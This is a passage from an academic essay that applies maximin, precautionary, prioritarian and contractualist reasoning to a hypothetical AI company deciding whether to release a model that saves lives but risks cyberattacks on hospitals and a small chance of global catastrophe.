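The best-known objection to maximin comes from Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Suppose you live in New York and are offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job you would have to fly there the next day. The plane might crash, so maximin requires you to take the New York job, however small the danger and however much you prefer the other. Someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely disaster.

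Rawls had not proposed maximin for decisions like this. In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice* he gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
2. The chooser cares very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

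Rawls thought the conditions worked best together and described maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. The flight meets only the third condition, because airlines have long safety records and you care a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi knew about these conditions, but he answered that maximin gives sensible advice only where expected utility gives nearly the same advice, and that where the two clearly differ, expected utility is right. This is convincing for flights, because we know the odds. When nobody knows the odds, an expected-utility calculation depends on someone's judgment of the probability, and it is less obvious that we should act on the result.

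Many economists reply that everyone has such probabilities, because people's choices reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, which doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would think of acting on the number. For the same reason, Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The complaint makes sense when someone refuses a gamble with excellent odds, but not when there are no odds to go by.

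### Precaution under Rawls's conditions

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that environmental policy should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. In his example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems wise to take the second. Gardiner thought climate change met his test, because nobody could reliably predict its costs, they might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to cut emissions.

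Gardiner also thought there was a reasonable case for including genetically modified crops, an example Sunstein now considers badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the principle even for the central environmental cases and argues that navigators' various safety practices match our intuitions better.

The principle may also be trivial. If we can avoid a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, we obviously should. In the cases people argue about, precaution means giving up a lot, so the second condition fails. Relaxing that condition makes the principle more useful, but Harsanyi's objection then applies again.

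Sunstein takes a middle course, asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much we would lose by guarding against it. We can often answer both questions roughly without knowing probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million. Under maximin, we would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb the loss. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to remove even one of them, it may have nothing left for other serious dangers, including some that are 90% likely.

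In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but thinks it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he worries about losing what he calls miracles, very large benefits of low or unknown probability. A ban on a dangerous technology may eliminate the best case along with the worst.

### Do AI releases meet the conditions?

Rawls's first condition largely holds for global catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that researchers want to predict have never happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. Many current methods may also give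 only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover just some of the ways a disaster could happen, while a company needs an upper bound to show that its AI model is safe enough.

Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where we know nothing about a probability, from bounded uncertainty, where we know that it lies within some range. In the example release, maximin matters only if the range for p extends to both sides of the aggregator's break-even point of 1.1 in 100 million. If experts agreed that p was between 1% and 5%, an aggregator would withhold the model without appealing to maximin, since even 1% means 80 million expected deaths. If they agreed that p was below one in a billion, an aggregator would release it.

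For an ordinary release it probably does. Some workshop participants thought that combining several weak sources of evidence could at least give estimates to the nearest order of magnitude, which would often be precise enough, but this is still only a hope.

The first condition is harder to meet for the attack on hospitals and water systems. Cybersecurity has better records than most areas of AI risk, though Jackson and colleagues still find severe problems with the data. The example sets the chance of a deadly attack at 1%. If p were zero, no probability would be unknown, so Rawls's conditions would give no reason to use maximin. The release would then go ahead because the aggregator's sum favors it.

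The second condition causes the most trouble. For each user, the model's benefit is equivalent to removing the risk of lightning, and most people would give up that protection without much regret. But together these gains save 100 lives, or 90 after subtracting the expected deaths from an attack, and it is hard to claim that society cares little about 90 lives. One answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. On that reading the condition holds, but it would also hold for a model that saved a million lives, and many people would think it too cautious to withhold such a model.

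Sunstein's comparison seems more sensible here. The catastrophe is millions of times worse than the attack, and 90 people die if the model is withheld. If the threat is credible, this is a fairly strong case for caution about the example release. The case for caution is much weaker for a model that could end most disease. In Sunstein's view, eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

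Extinction clearly meets the third condition, but it is less clear that withholding the model would prevent extinction. Maximin is attractive because it guarantees an acceptable minimum. One company cannot guarantee that minimum by withholding its model if rivals will soon release equally dangerous ones. A government that could stop all developers might be able to.

Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic in order to exclude fantasies. But as Sunstein notes, someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must already have some idea of its probability. If that probability is completely unknown, we cannot tell whether it is too small to worry about.

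### The precautionary principle in law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues compare the position of AI experts with that of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador said these states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

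The legal scholar John McGinnis opposed regulating AI for existential risk, arguing that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while its dangers are speculative. He cited Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he supported an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and asked regulators to choose the cheapest measures that would work. Druzin and colleagues say that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction from AI but general agreement that it is above zero, so Sunstein's principle would justify regulation.

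This is a fair reading of Sunstein, but it does not settle how much regulation is justified. A probability above zero is a very weak requirement that many harmless activities would meet. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong form of the principle because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Light measures such as safety tests and incident reports are easy to defend using Druzin and colleagues' argument, but justifying a ban on a useful model also requires showing that the model's benefits are worth giving up.

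They also discuss a stronger version, in which the developer must prove that its product is safe. They find it logical to place this burden on AI developers, and argue that no AI product should reach the market until its potential harms, including any existential threat, are fully understood. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. Since nobody can establish the value of p, the company in the example could not meet this standard. Probably no other frontier developer could either, so in practice the standard would amount to a ban on releasing frontier models.

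### One release or the whole series

Even a precautionary principle with a clear threshold can give different results depending on how many decisions it is applied to at once. Vredenburgh argues this in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Vredenburgh considers a principle that forbids any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. A single release may add so little risk that the principle doesn't apply, and since the model is useful, the company should go ahead. The same may be true of each of the next hundred releases. But their combined risk may be high enough for the principle to forbid the series as a whole.

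An aggregator who ignores very small probabilities has the same problem with risks that add up. In practice the precautionary limit would also be vague, so no single release would ever seem to cross it. The severity of the harm can build up in a similar way. Vredenburgh compares AI with the banking system, where years of deregulation and falling cash reserves had little visible effect until the system could no longer withstand a shock.

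She finds nothing in the principle to determine whether we should judge one release or all of them together. The two approaches give conflicting answers, so no answer can be right on both. She expects politicians to take a short-term view, as they have with climate change, and let the risk grow.

Pure maximin avoids this problem by ignoring probability. It forbids even the first release if that release could cause extinction. But anyone who adds Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic needs a threshold, and must again decide how many releases to count.

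### Who is the worst-off person?

The second kind of maximin protects the worst-off person, rather than guarding against the worst case. It depends on how well off people end up, so we can't tell from the figures in the example who that person is. The non-users lose most from the release, but they could still be better off than others.

Suppose we measure how badly off people are by their chance of dying within the year. If the person at greatest risk is a seriously ill user, the release lowers that person's risk by 1 in 10 million, which leaves them better off as long as p is smaller than that. The rule then permits the release up to a limit on p about nine times as high as the aggregator's. If the person at greatest risk is instead a patient who depends on one of the vulnerable hospitals and doesn't use the model, the release makes that person worse off, and the rule forbids it even if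 p is zero. This case is realistic, because people who rely on poorly defended hospitals may well be poor and ill. The verdict could also change if we measured wealth or length of life instead of current risk.

An ex post version, which looks at what actually happens to people, has an even stranger result. Some people will die young this year whether or not the company releases the model. If all such deaths are equally bad for the person who dies, the worst-off person does equally badly under every option, so under this rule the death of everyone on Earth is as acceptable as one early death.

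Harsanyi objected to the difference principle too. In one of his cases, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would fully recover, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is clearly worse off, though it would do the other patient much more good. Harsanyi found it still more disturbing that, under the principle, a trivial interest of the worst-off person overrides the most important interests of everyone else.

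Rawls held that people sacrificed for a greater total benefit are treated merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource does not use them as a means, at least if they had no prior claim to it. Even if it did, denying the first patient a full recovery to give the second a few months would be a worse violation. This reply works well for the antibiotic but less well for the example release, where non-users would lose some of the safety they already have and the company would be exposing them to a new danger.

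Rawls warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory probably is. Harsanyi agreed that this was true of counterexamples to a theory's details, but he thought his own counterexamples counted against the basic principle of Rawls's theory.

### Leximin and prioritarianism

Leximin, which Rawls preferred where maximin was not specific enough, breaks ties by comparing the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst off, and so on until there is a difference. If all early deaths are equally bad, the outcome with fewer of them is better under leximin, which removes the strange result about extinction. In the example, releasing the model is better under leximin if nothing goes wrong and worse if there is an attack or a catastrophe, so a company would still need some way to weigh these possibilities. Leximin also requires giving the antibiotic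 to the patient with cancer, because it keeps the absolute priority that Harsanyi objected to.

Prioritarianism gives that up. A prioritarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, as an aggregator does, but counts a gain for more if it goes to someone worse off. If u₁ to uₙ are the levels of wellbeing of n people, the total is

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

where f always rises, but more slowly at higher levels. Suppose f is the square root. Raising one person from 16 to 25 then counts the same as raising another from 100 to 121, because each adds 1 to the total. The worse-off person's 9 units count as much as the other person's 21. In Harsanyi's case, a prioritarian would probably treat the healthier patient, since decades of life outweigh a few months unless the extra weight is enormous.

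Prioritarianism gives a fairly definite answer for the example release. Let w be the number of users' deaths that count the same as the death of one of the million exposed non-users, and suppose that everyone else in the world counts the same as a user. If p is zero, a prioritarian approves the release when 100 is greater than 10 × w, or when w is below 10. A weight of 10 is a lot of priority, because with the square root, a small loss counts ten times as much only if the person who suffers it has a hundredth of the other's wellbeing. If w were 5, the weighted saving would be 50 lives instead of 90. The release would still go ahead, but the highest acceptable p would fall from about 1.1 to 0.6 in 100 million. The exposed non-users are too small a part of the world's population for their extra weight to change the weighted loss from a catastrophe much. If the users were the worse-off group,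 w would be below 1 and a prioritarian would have a stronger case for release than an aggregator.

People who worry about worst cases can make a similar compromise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to give bad outcomes more weight without ignoring the other outcomes, and argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for this than aversion to unknown probabilities. A company that weighted the catastrophe at ten times its probability, and changed nothing else, would lower its limit on p from 1.1 in 100 million to 1.1 in a billion, but it would still need to estimate p.

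Most people seem to prefer a compromise. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people had to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most rejected both maximizing the average alone and the difference principle. They wanted to maximize the average while keeping everyone above a decent minimum.

### Whether priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch

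Bostrom thinks concern for the worst off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old and the ill have the most to gain and are less able to wait for a safer launch. People who are badly off also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

Strict maximin over persons would take this much further. Suppose the worst-off person has one year left to live and a successful launch would give them 1,400 years. By Bostrom's simple comparison of life expectancies, the launch would be good for that person at any risk of extinction below about 99.9%, compared with the 97% he calculates for an average person. If extinction were impossible without the launch, maximin over outcomes would forbid it at any risk above zero.

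Bostrom considers whether young people in poor countries complicate his argument, since they are badly off but may have many years left. He finds that people in poor countries, despite being younger, still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, which strengthens his case.

The argument also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. If people with few years left count as worse off, old people get more weight and the launch should come sooner. If people who have lived fewer years so far count as worse off, the young get more weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years. He thinks it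 more plausible to compare the total length of their lives, which is the same for both.

The assumption Bostrom calls the "full cup" view would make the best launch date significantly later. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer is not significantly better, because the person has already had a full life. A successful launch would then be worth less, since much of its benefit is extra years beyond 70. The young would also count as worse off than the old, because they might not reach 70, and an early launch could raise that risk. The old would have little to lose from the launch, but their interests would count for less.

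Bostrom rejects this view as well. He suspects it appeals to people because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and poor prospects, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value living longer, even in poor health. It doesn't show that an 80-year-old's claim to live to 200 is as strong as a 30-year-old's claim to reach 70, and a prioritarian needs to compare those claims before choosing a launch date.

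## Contractualism: a release each person could accept

Contractualism requires the company to be able to justify the release to each person separately. Unlike prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off but still adds up different people's gains and losses, it does not let small gains to a billion users outweigh the objection of one non-user who stands to lose more. This protects the people who depend on the vulnerable hospitals far better than aggregation does. But it can also permit a larger risk of killing everyone than an aggregator would accept, because a tiny risk to each of 8 billion people gives none of them a strong objection.

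### Scanlon's test

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon applied the test of reasonable rejection to general principles of conduct, not to single acts. In the example, one principle allows companies to release models of this kind and the other forbids it.

Endörfer sets out two constraints on reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, people may object only on their own behalf, for reasons that anyone in their position would normally have, so nobody can object that a principle lowers total welfare. Under the greater burden principle, people cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In simple cases, then, a contractualist compares the strongest individual complaint against each principle and chooses the principle with the weakest one.

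Contractualism differs from maximin, despite the resemblance, because the strength of a person's complaint depends on what they stand to lose, not on how badly off they are. In Harsanyi's antibiotic case, a contractualist would normally treat the otherwise healthy patient, who has far more to lose than the one with terminal cancer.

Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. The viewers' combined annoyance might outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free Jones however many people were watching, because no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

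The usual defence of this answer is the separateness of persons. According to *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), each viewer misses a few minutes of football, but nobody experiences the combined annoyance. This defence is persuasive when the harms are very unequal. It is less so when they are equal, because nobody experiences a hundred deaths either, and most people would still save a hundred strangers rather than ten. Scanlon agreed that numbers can matter when the harms are equal. If a rescuer could save either one person or two others and ignored the difference in numbers, the second of the two could complain that their presence had made no difference to the decision.

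### Judging by each person's prospects

Jones's injury is certain, but the harms from an AI release are not, so ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by its probability. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this view with a case about a virus that will kill a million children if the authorities do nothing. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks the authorities should choose the second vaccine, even though about a thousand children would die.

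Frick's argument starts with a single child. In Rüger's (2018) version in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, which makes the risky vaccine worth 9.99 to the child and the safe one 8. Anyone who cared only about this child would pick the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, and since no child's treatment affects another's, it is hard to see why the choice should change when there are a million of them. Afterwards, the authorities can tell every family that they did what was best for its child on the evidence they had. Rüger finds this argument very seductive but rejects it.

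The company in the example has no such answer for its non-users, who get nothing from the model. If p is zero, the comparison is:

- complaint of each exposed non-user against release: a 1 in 100,000 chance of death
- complaint of each user against withholding: a 1 in 10 million chance of death

The non-user's complaint is 100 times as strong as a user's, so the company must withhold the model, and adding another billion users would not change that. The release becomes acceptable only when the risk to each exposed non-user falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million, which means cutting the chance of a deadly attack from 1% to 0.01%. The release would then cause 0.1 deaths in expectation and prevent 100. An aggregator would accept a 10% chance of an attack, which is a thousand times higher.

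The result also depends on how the benefits are spread. Suppose the model saved the same 100 lives, but all among a million seriously ill users. Each user's chance of survival would rise by 1 in 10,000, ten times what each exposed non-user loses, and the release would pass. A company trying to persuade an ex ante contractualist would therefore have a stronger case if its model greatly helped some people than if it spread small benefits over many.

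Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that cases like the example are exceptions. When people face similar risks and share similar benefits, each of them prefers whatever is best on average, so the ex ante view amounts to aggregation. If the example's gains and losses from use and attack were spread evenly over everyone alive, each person's risk of death would fall by 1 in 80 million and rise by 1 in 800 million, and nobody would have a reason to object. Fried accepts that giving a veto to people who face much greater risks than others is a real and desirable alternative to aggregation. But she doubts that it matters often, and she suspects that contractualists would abandon it if it meant giving up too much. The example is a test of that suspicion, because protecting the non-users would mean a net loss of 90 lives.

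James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also takes the ex ante side but does not see its overlap with cost-benefit reasoning as a problem. He thinks public institutions may add up costs and benefits when a policy improves everyone's prospects and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risk they face. He notes that the chance of killing someone on one drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but the authority that sets the traffic rules must consider thousands of drives together. By the same reasoning, a regulator might have to object to a pattern of releases even if no company had to consider the risk from its own release.

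### A risk that everyone shares

Suppose the hospitals and water systems repair their software, which removes the risk of an attack and leaves only the risk of a global catastrophe. The release now prevents 100 expected deaths and causes 8 billion × p. For an aggregator, it breaks even when p is 1.25 in 100 million, up from 1.1 in 100 million when deaths from an attack also had to be subtracted.

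The ex ante contractualist compares individuals again. About 7 billion people do not use the model, and each has a complaint of size p against release. Each user gains 1 in 10 million but also faces the catastrophe, so a user's complaint against withholding is 1 in 10 million minus p. The release passes as long as

p ≤ 1 in 10 million − p

or

p ≤ 1 in 20 million

This is 5 in 100 million, four times the aggregator's limit. Across 8 billion people, a risk at that level means 400 expected deaths, against 100 lives saved.

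Contractualism was a thousand times stricter than aggregation about the attack, but it is four times laxer about extinction. It compares individual complaints without adding them together. A heavy risk to a few people therefore gives each of them a strong complaint that no number of small gains can outweigh, while a small risk to everyone produces only weak complaints, however many people have them. At the contractualist limit for extinction risk, each user gains exactly as much as each non-user loses, although there are seven times as many non-users. The physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million for the Brookhaven collider lies between the contractualist and aggregative limits, so a model known to carry that risk would pass the contractualist test and fail the aggregative one.

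Contractualists need not accept the assumption in these sums that exposing someone to a danger is no worse than failing to save them from one. Endörfer cites Rahul Kumar's point that people can object to the kind of conduct a principle allows as well as to its effects. If a risk that the company creates counted four times as much as an equal risk that it fails to remove, the ex ante limit on p would fall to the aggregator's 1.25 in 100 million, and a higher weight would make it stricter than that. But the weight would have to come from an argument about harming and helping, because comparing complaints one by one does not provide it.

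### When someone learns who the victims are

The ex ante view is least convincing when we know in advance who the victims will be. Frick's case includes a third vaccine that would cure 999,000 children but, because of a genetic peculiarity, do nothing for a known group of 1,000. It would leave as many children dead as the risky vaccine would on average. But these 1,000 children can object that they face certain death, so Frick rejects the third vaccine.

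In Rüger's variant, doctors have tested the children and know that exactly 1,000 carry the gene, but they have lost the names in a computer failure. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being a carrier, and the vaccine becomes acceptable. If a technician recovers the records, the vaccine becomes unacceptable again, though nothing about it or the children has changed.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose between two options. He can shoot at the one box with weak glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages disfigured. Disfigurement lowers a life's value from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in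 the weak box. Killing the hostage in that box then gives each of them an expected value of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for disfiguring the other 25, so an ex ante contractualist would choose the killing. It is hard to believe that being unable to see into the boxes could justify this choice.

The ex ante view gives an AI company a reason not to investigate who would be harmed. Suppose the company has reduced the attack risk to the permitted 1 in 10 million for each of the million non-users, but an investigation would show that any attack must hit one particular hospital with 1,000 patients. Each patient would then face a risk of 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. Without the investigation, the release would be permitted. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would be impossible or too expensive. This weakens the company's reason not to investigate, but the patients' protection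 still depends on how much an investigation would cost.

Choosing people by lottery for deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, so Frick also has to explain why it is wrong. His Decomposition Test requires each step to be justifiable to each person. The lottery might pass, but the experiments would fail because by then the researchers know whom they are harming. Fried discusses a similar case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But according to Kamm, it must not rig the brakes so that a driver cannot stop for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die because the driver stopped. This suggests that an AI company might have to shut down its model if it learned that someone was about to use it to attack a particular hospital, even if more people would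 die from the shutdown than from the attack.

### Judging by the harms people would suffer

Ex post contractualists think that not knowing who will be harmed does not weaken a complaint. Reibetanz Moreau, whose minefield case showed how the two standpoints can conflict, holds that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person, whoever it is, has a complaint based on the full harm. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, gives what he considers the best argument for this view. A guardian who looked after all the children and knew everything about them would object to the risky vaccine on behalf of those it will fail. We know there will be such children, so each family's willingness to accept the gamble shows only that the families are badly informed.

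Almost every useful activity eventually kills someone. Falling aircraft parts will sooner or later injure a person who never flies, and that injury is worse than what any one passenger would lose if flying stopped. On the ex post view, air travel is therefore wrong unless something else, such as compensation, answers the victim's complaint. Fried borrows the economist John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for a world in which someone can veto nearly everything. She thinks contractualists must choose between an ex ante view that usually amounts to aggregation and an ex post view that nobody could live by.

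Scanlon tried to avoid gridlock by allowing a broadcaster to build new transmission towers if it took adequate precautions, even though some workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried thinks the real difference between the cases is that Jones's injury is certain and the workers' injuries are only likely. She objects that certainty depends on how we describe an act. A flu vaccine that kills one person in a million is very unlikely to kill any particular patient, but if ten million people take it, we should expect ten deaths. Scanlon later moved away from the ex post view and, Rüger notes, credited an early version of Frick's paper.

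Reibetanz Moreau's rule does not apply to the example release by itself, because there is a 99% chance of no attack. It might apply to a series of similar releases, since the chance of at least one deadly attack is 63% after 100 releases and over 99% after 500. Steuwer makes the same point about geography. A chemical might save every Californian from losing a finger but give each of them an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that it kills someone is 63% across the state's 40 million people, but about 1% among the 450,000 people in Santa Barbara County. An ex post contractualist might forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every county to use it, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

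A stricter rule would give full weight to every death that might occur. Releasing the model might kill non-users, and some users would die if the company withheld it, so the strongest complaints on the two sides would be equal. If numbers may break the tie, the 1,000 people who might die in an attack outnumber the 100 users who would die without the model, and the company must withhold it. If there is any chance of extinction, 8 billion people count in favor of withholding. The rule then gives the same verdict as maximin over outcomes and, like maximin, ignores probability.

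### Discounting by the probability of the outcome

An ex post contractualist can avoid these results by discounting complaints without going back to named individuals. On Steuwer's approach, the contractualist ranks people in each possible outcome by how strong their complaint would be, then discounts the complaint at each rank by the chance that whoever holds that rank is harmed at all.

Curran applies this method to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI safety. The research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. On average this saves 50 lives, but in every outcome either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. Each of the 100 million people therefore has a complaint against death that is discounted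 to 5 in 10 million of its full strength, which makes it far weaker than any patient's. If each person's risk were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research than with it, and there would be about 50 complaints of nearly full strength.

In the example release, the attack resembles Arthur's catastrophe, because all its deaths occur together in one unlikely outcome. The attack produces 1,000 complaints, each worth 1% of a death. The users' gains are more like the independent case. If the model helps users separately, about 100 of them will almost certainly die without it, and the first fifty or so in the ranking have complaints of almost full strength. When p is zero, the strongest complaint against withholding is therefore about 100 times the strongest complaint against release, so the discounted ex post view permits the release that the ex ante view forbade.

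It also permits far more. If the attack risk is gone, each person's complaint about a catastrophe is a probability p of dying. A user who would die without the model gains a 1 − p chance of surviving, because the release saves that user only if no catastrophe happens. The release passes as long as p is no more than 1 − p, so the limit is one half. At that limit, the company would be accepting 4 billion expected deaths to save about 100 people. This follows from comparing complaints strictly one at a time, and I doubt that any contractualist would defend it.

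Steuwer shows why the method goes wrong when a risk is shared. Suppose a roulette wheel is certain to kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, while a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing them all. Each causes one expected death and gives each resident the same risk. With the wheel, someone has a complaint of full strength, whereas with the gas the strongest complaint has only one 40-millionth of that strength. An ex post contractualist who wants to treat the two alike has to add up the complaints about the gas, and it is then hard to explain why nobody may add up the viewers' complaints about missing the football.

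### Whose complaints count

Steuwer concludes that the choice between ex ante and ex post is badly framed, since nobody who is uncertain about the outcome can judge by it. The disagreement is about whose complaints matter. Frick counts the complaints of people we can identify at a reasonable cost. Ex post contractualists count the complaints of whoever turns out to suffer, and who that is could depend on what happens. Steuwer counts the complaints of people whose fate is already settled, even if nobody can identify them.

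In one of Steuwer's cases, a government can stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen only by releasing a hazard over Florida or California. In Florida a man called Bob Johnson would lose his leg, while in California the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition would die. Steuwer would choose Florida, because that resident would be certain to die in California, even though nobody knows who they are. If a roulette wheel instead picked the Californian victim at random, he would choose California, because at the time of the decision every Californian would have only a tiny chance of dying.

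Steuwer calls victims of the first sort doomed and those of the second sort luckless, and he thinks we owe the doomed a stronger justification because they never had a chance. He cites a possibly apocryphal wartime story about an air base where crews had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half the pilots on one-way flights with more bombs would have saved the other half, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the base was right. Others might think that sparing pilots certain death was a terrible reason to reject a plan that would have doubled the number of survivors.

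The distinction could reverse the ex ante verdict on the example release. Whether criminals attack a hospital depends on choices they have not yet made, so the non-users are at risk of being luckless. Some of the users whom the model would save may already have an illness that will kill them unless the model detects it. Those users are doomed without the model, and on Steuwer's view each has a complaint of nearly full strength against withholding it. If the model instead saves users by preventing accidents, who would be saved is no more settled than who would die in an attack, and the verdict again favors the non-users. To apply this view, a company would need to know how its model saves lives as well as how many it saves.

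Rüger doubts that a moral theory should rest on objective chance, which may not exist if the laws of physics determine everything. Steuwer replies that chance can exist at the level of people and their choices even if it does not exist among particles. For example, nobody could predict the next election from everything known about voters, and an agent can choose to toss a coin but cannot choose the exact force that makes it land heads. Suikkanen tries a different compromise, an ex post view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

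### Why preventing a catastrophe generates weak claims

Curran uses the philanthropist to illustrate a wider problem. People who want to protect the distant future usually argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction saves an enormous number of lives on average. Curran accepts this, and accepts that future people have the same claims on us as anyone alive, but she argues that their claims are still very weak because we can rarely change any one person's prospects by much. It makes no difference whether the claims are discounted ex ante or ex post, since a catastrophe that kills everyone gives each person the same small chance of death either way. Anyone who refuses to add up different people's claims must therefore favour the ten patients.

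Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, reaches a similar conclusion about charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave and certain harms before any number of trivial ones, as with Jones.
2. The same applies to probabilities. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, we should probably save Amy, even though eliminating the others' risk would save two lives on average and eliminating hers would save half a life.
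3. Bed nets reduce some people's risk of death far more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

The third step is the least secure. A donor does not know which child a net will save, and Fischer and his co-author admit that the benefit to each possible recipient may be fairly small. They concede that even a contractualist should favor preventing extinction if the risk from AI is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough, but they doubt that most people should believe these conditions hold.

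Given this concession, an ex ante contractualist would forbid the release of a model that raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, because everyone on Earth would have a complaint 1,000 times as strong as a user's gain in the example. Ex ante contractualism is more permissive than aggregation only within a narrow range of very small risks.

The two views differ much more about future generations. Counting 10¹⁷ future people reduces the aggregator's limit on p to about one in a million billion but leaves the ex ante contractualist's limit at 5 in 100 million, because no future person has a stronger complaint than someone alive today. Rethink Priorities adds that any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist, which further weakens that person's complaint.

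Curran considers the reply that some catastrophes are quite likely to begin with. She answers that a claim depends on how far we can reduce a danger, not on how large the danger is. This answer is fair for a philanthropist with a small donation, but it helps less for a company whose own model would create the danger, since the company could remove all of that added risk by withholding the model.

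She also accepts that her argument might count against contractualism instead of against protecting the future, since much of what governments do to prepare for natural disasters has the same structure as Arthur's research. Steuwer suggests that a large enough number of statistical deaths could override contractualist principles, just as many philosophers who believe in rights think we may override them to avert a moral catastrophe. This would rule out a 50% chance of extinction. But someone would have to decide how many deaths are enough, and then count the statistical deaths to see whether a risk reaches that number.

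### Adding only comparable complaints

Partial aggregation is a compromise for people who would save Jones from the shocks but would also save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. It lets us add up only those complaints that are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side. Curran takes her account of relevance from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who holds that people may give their own interests some extra weight. Nobody has to give up their legs to save a stranger's life, but they must accept a headache to save one, so a headache is not relevant to a death. Curran applies this to risk with the example of a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He must cross despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a very large one.

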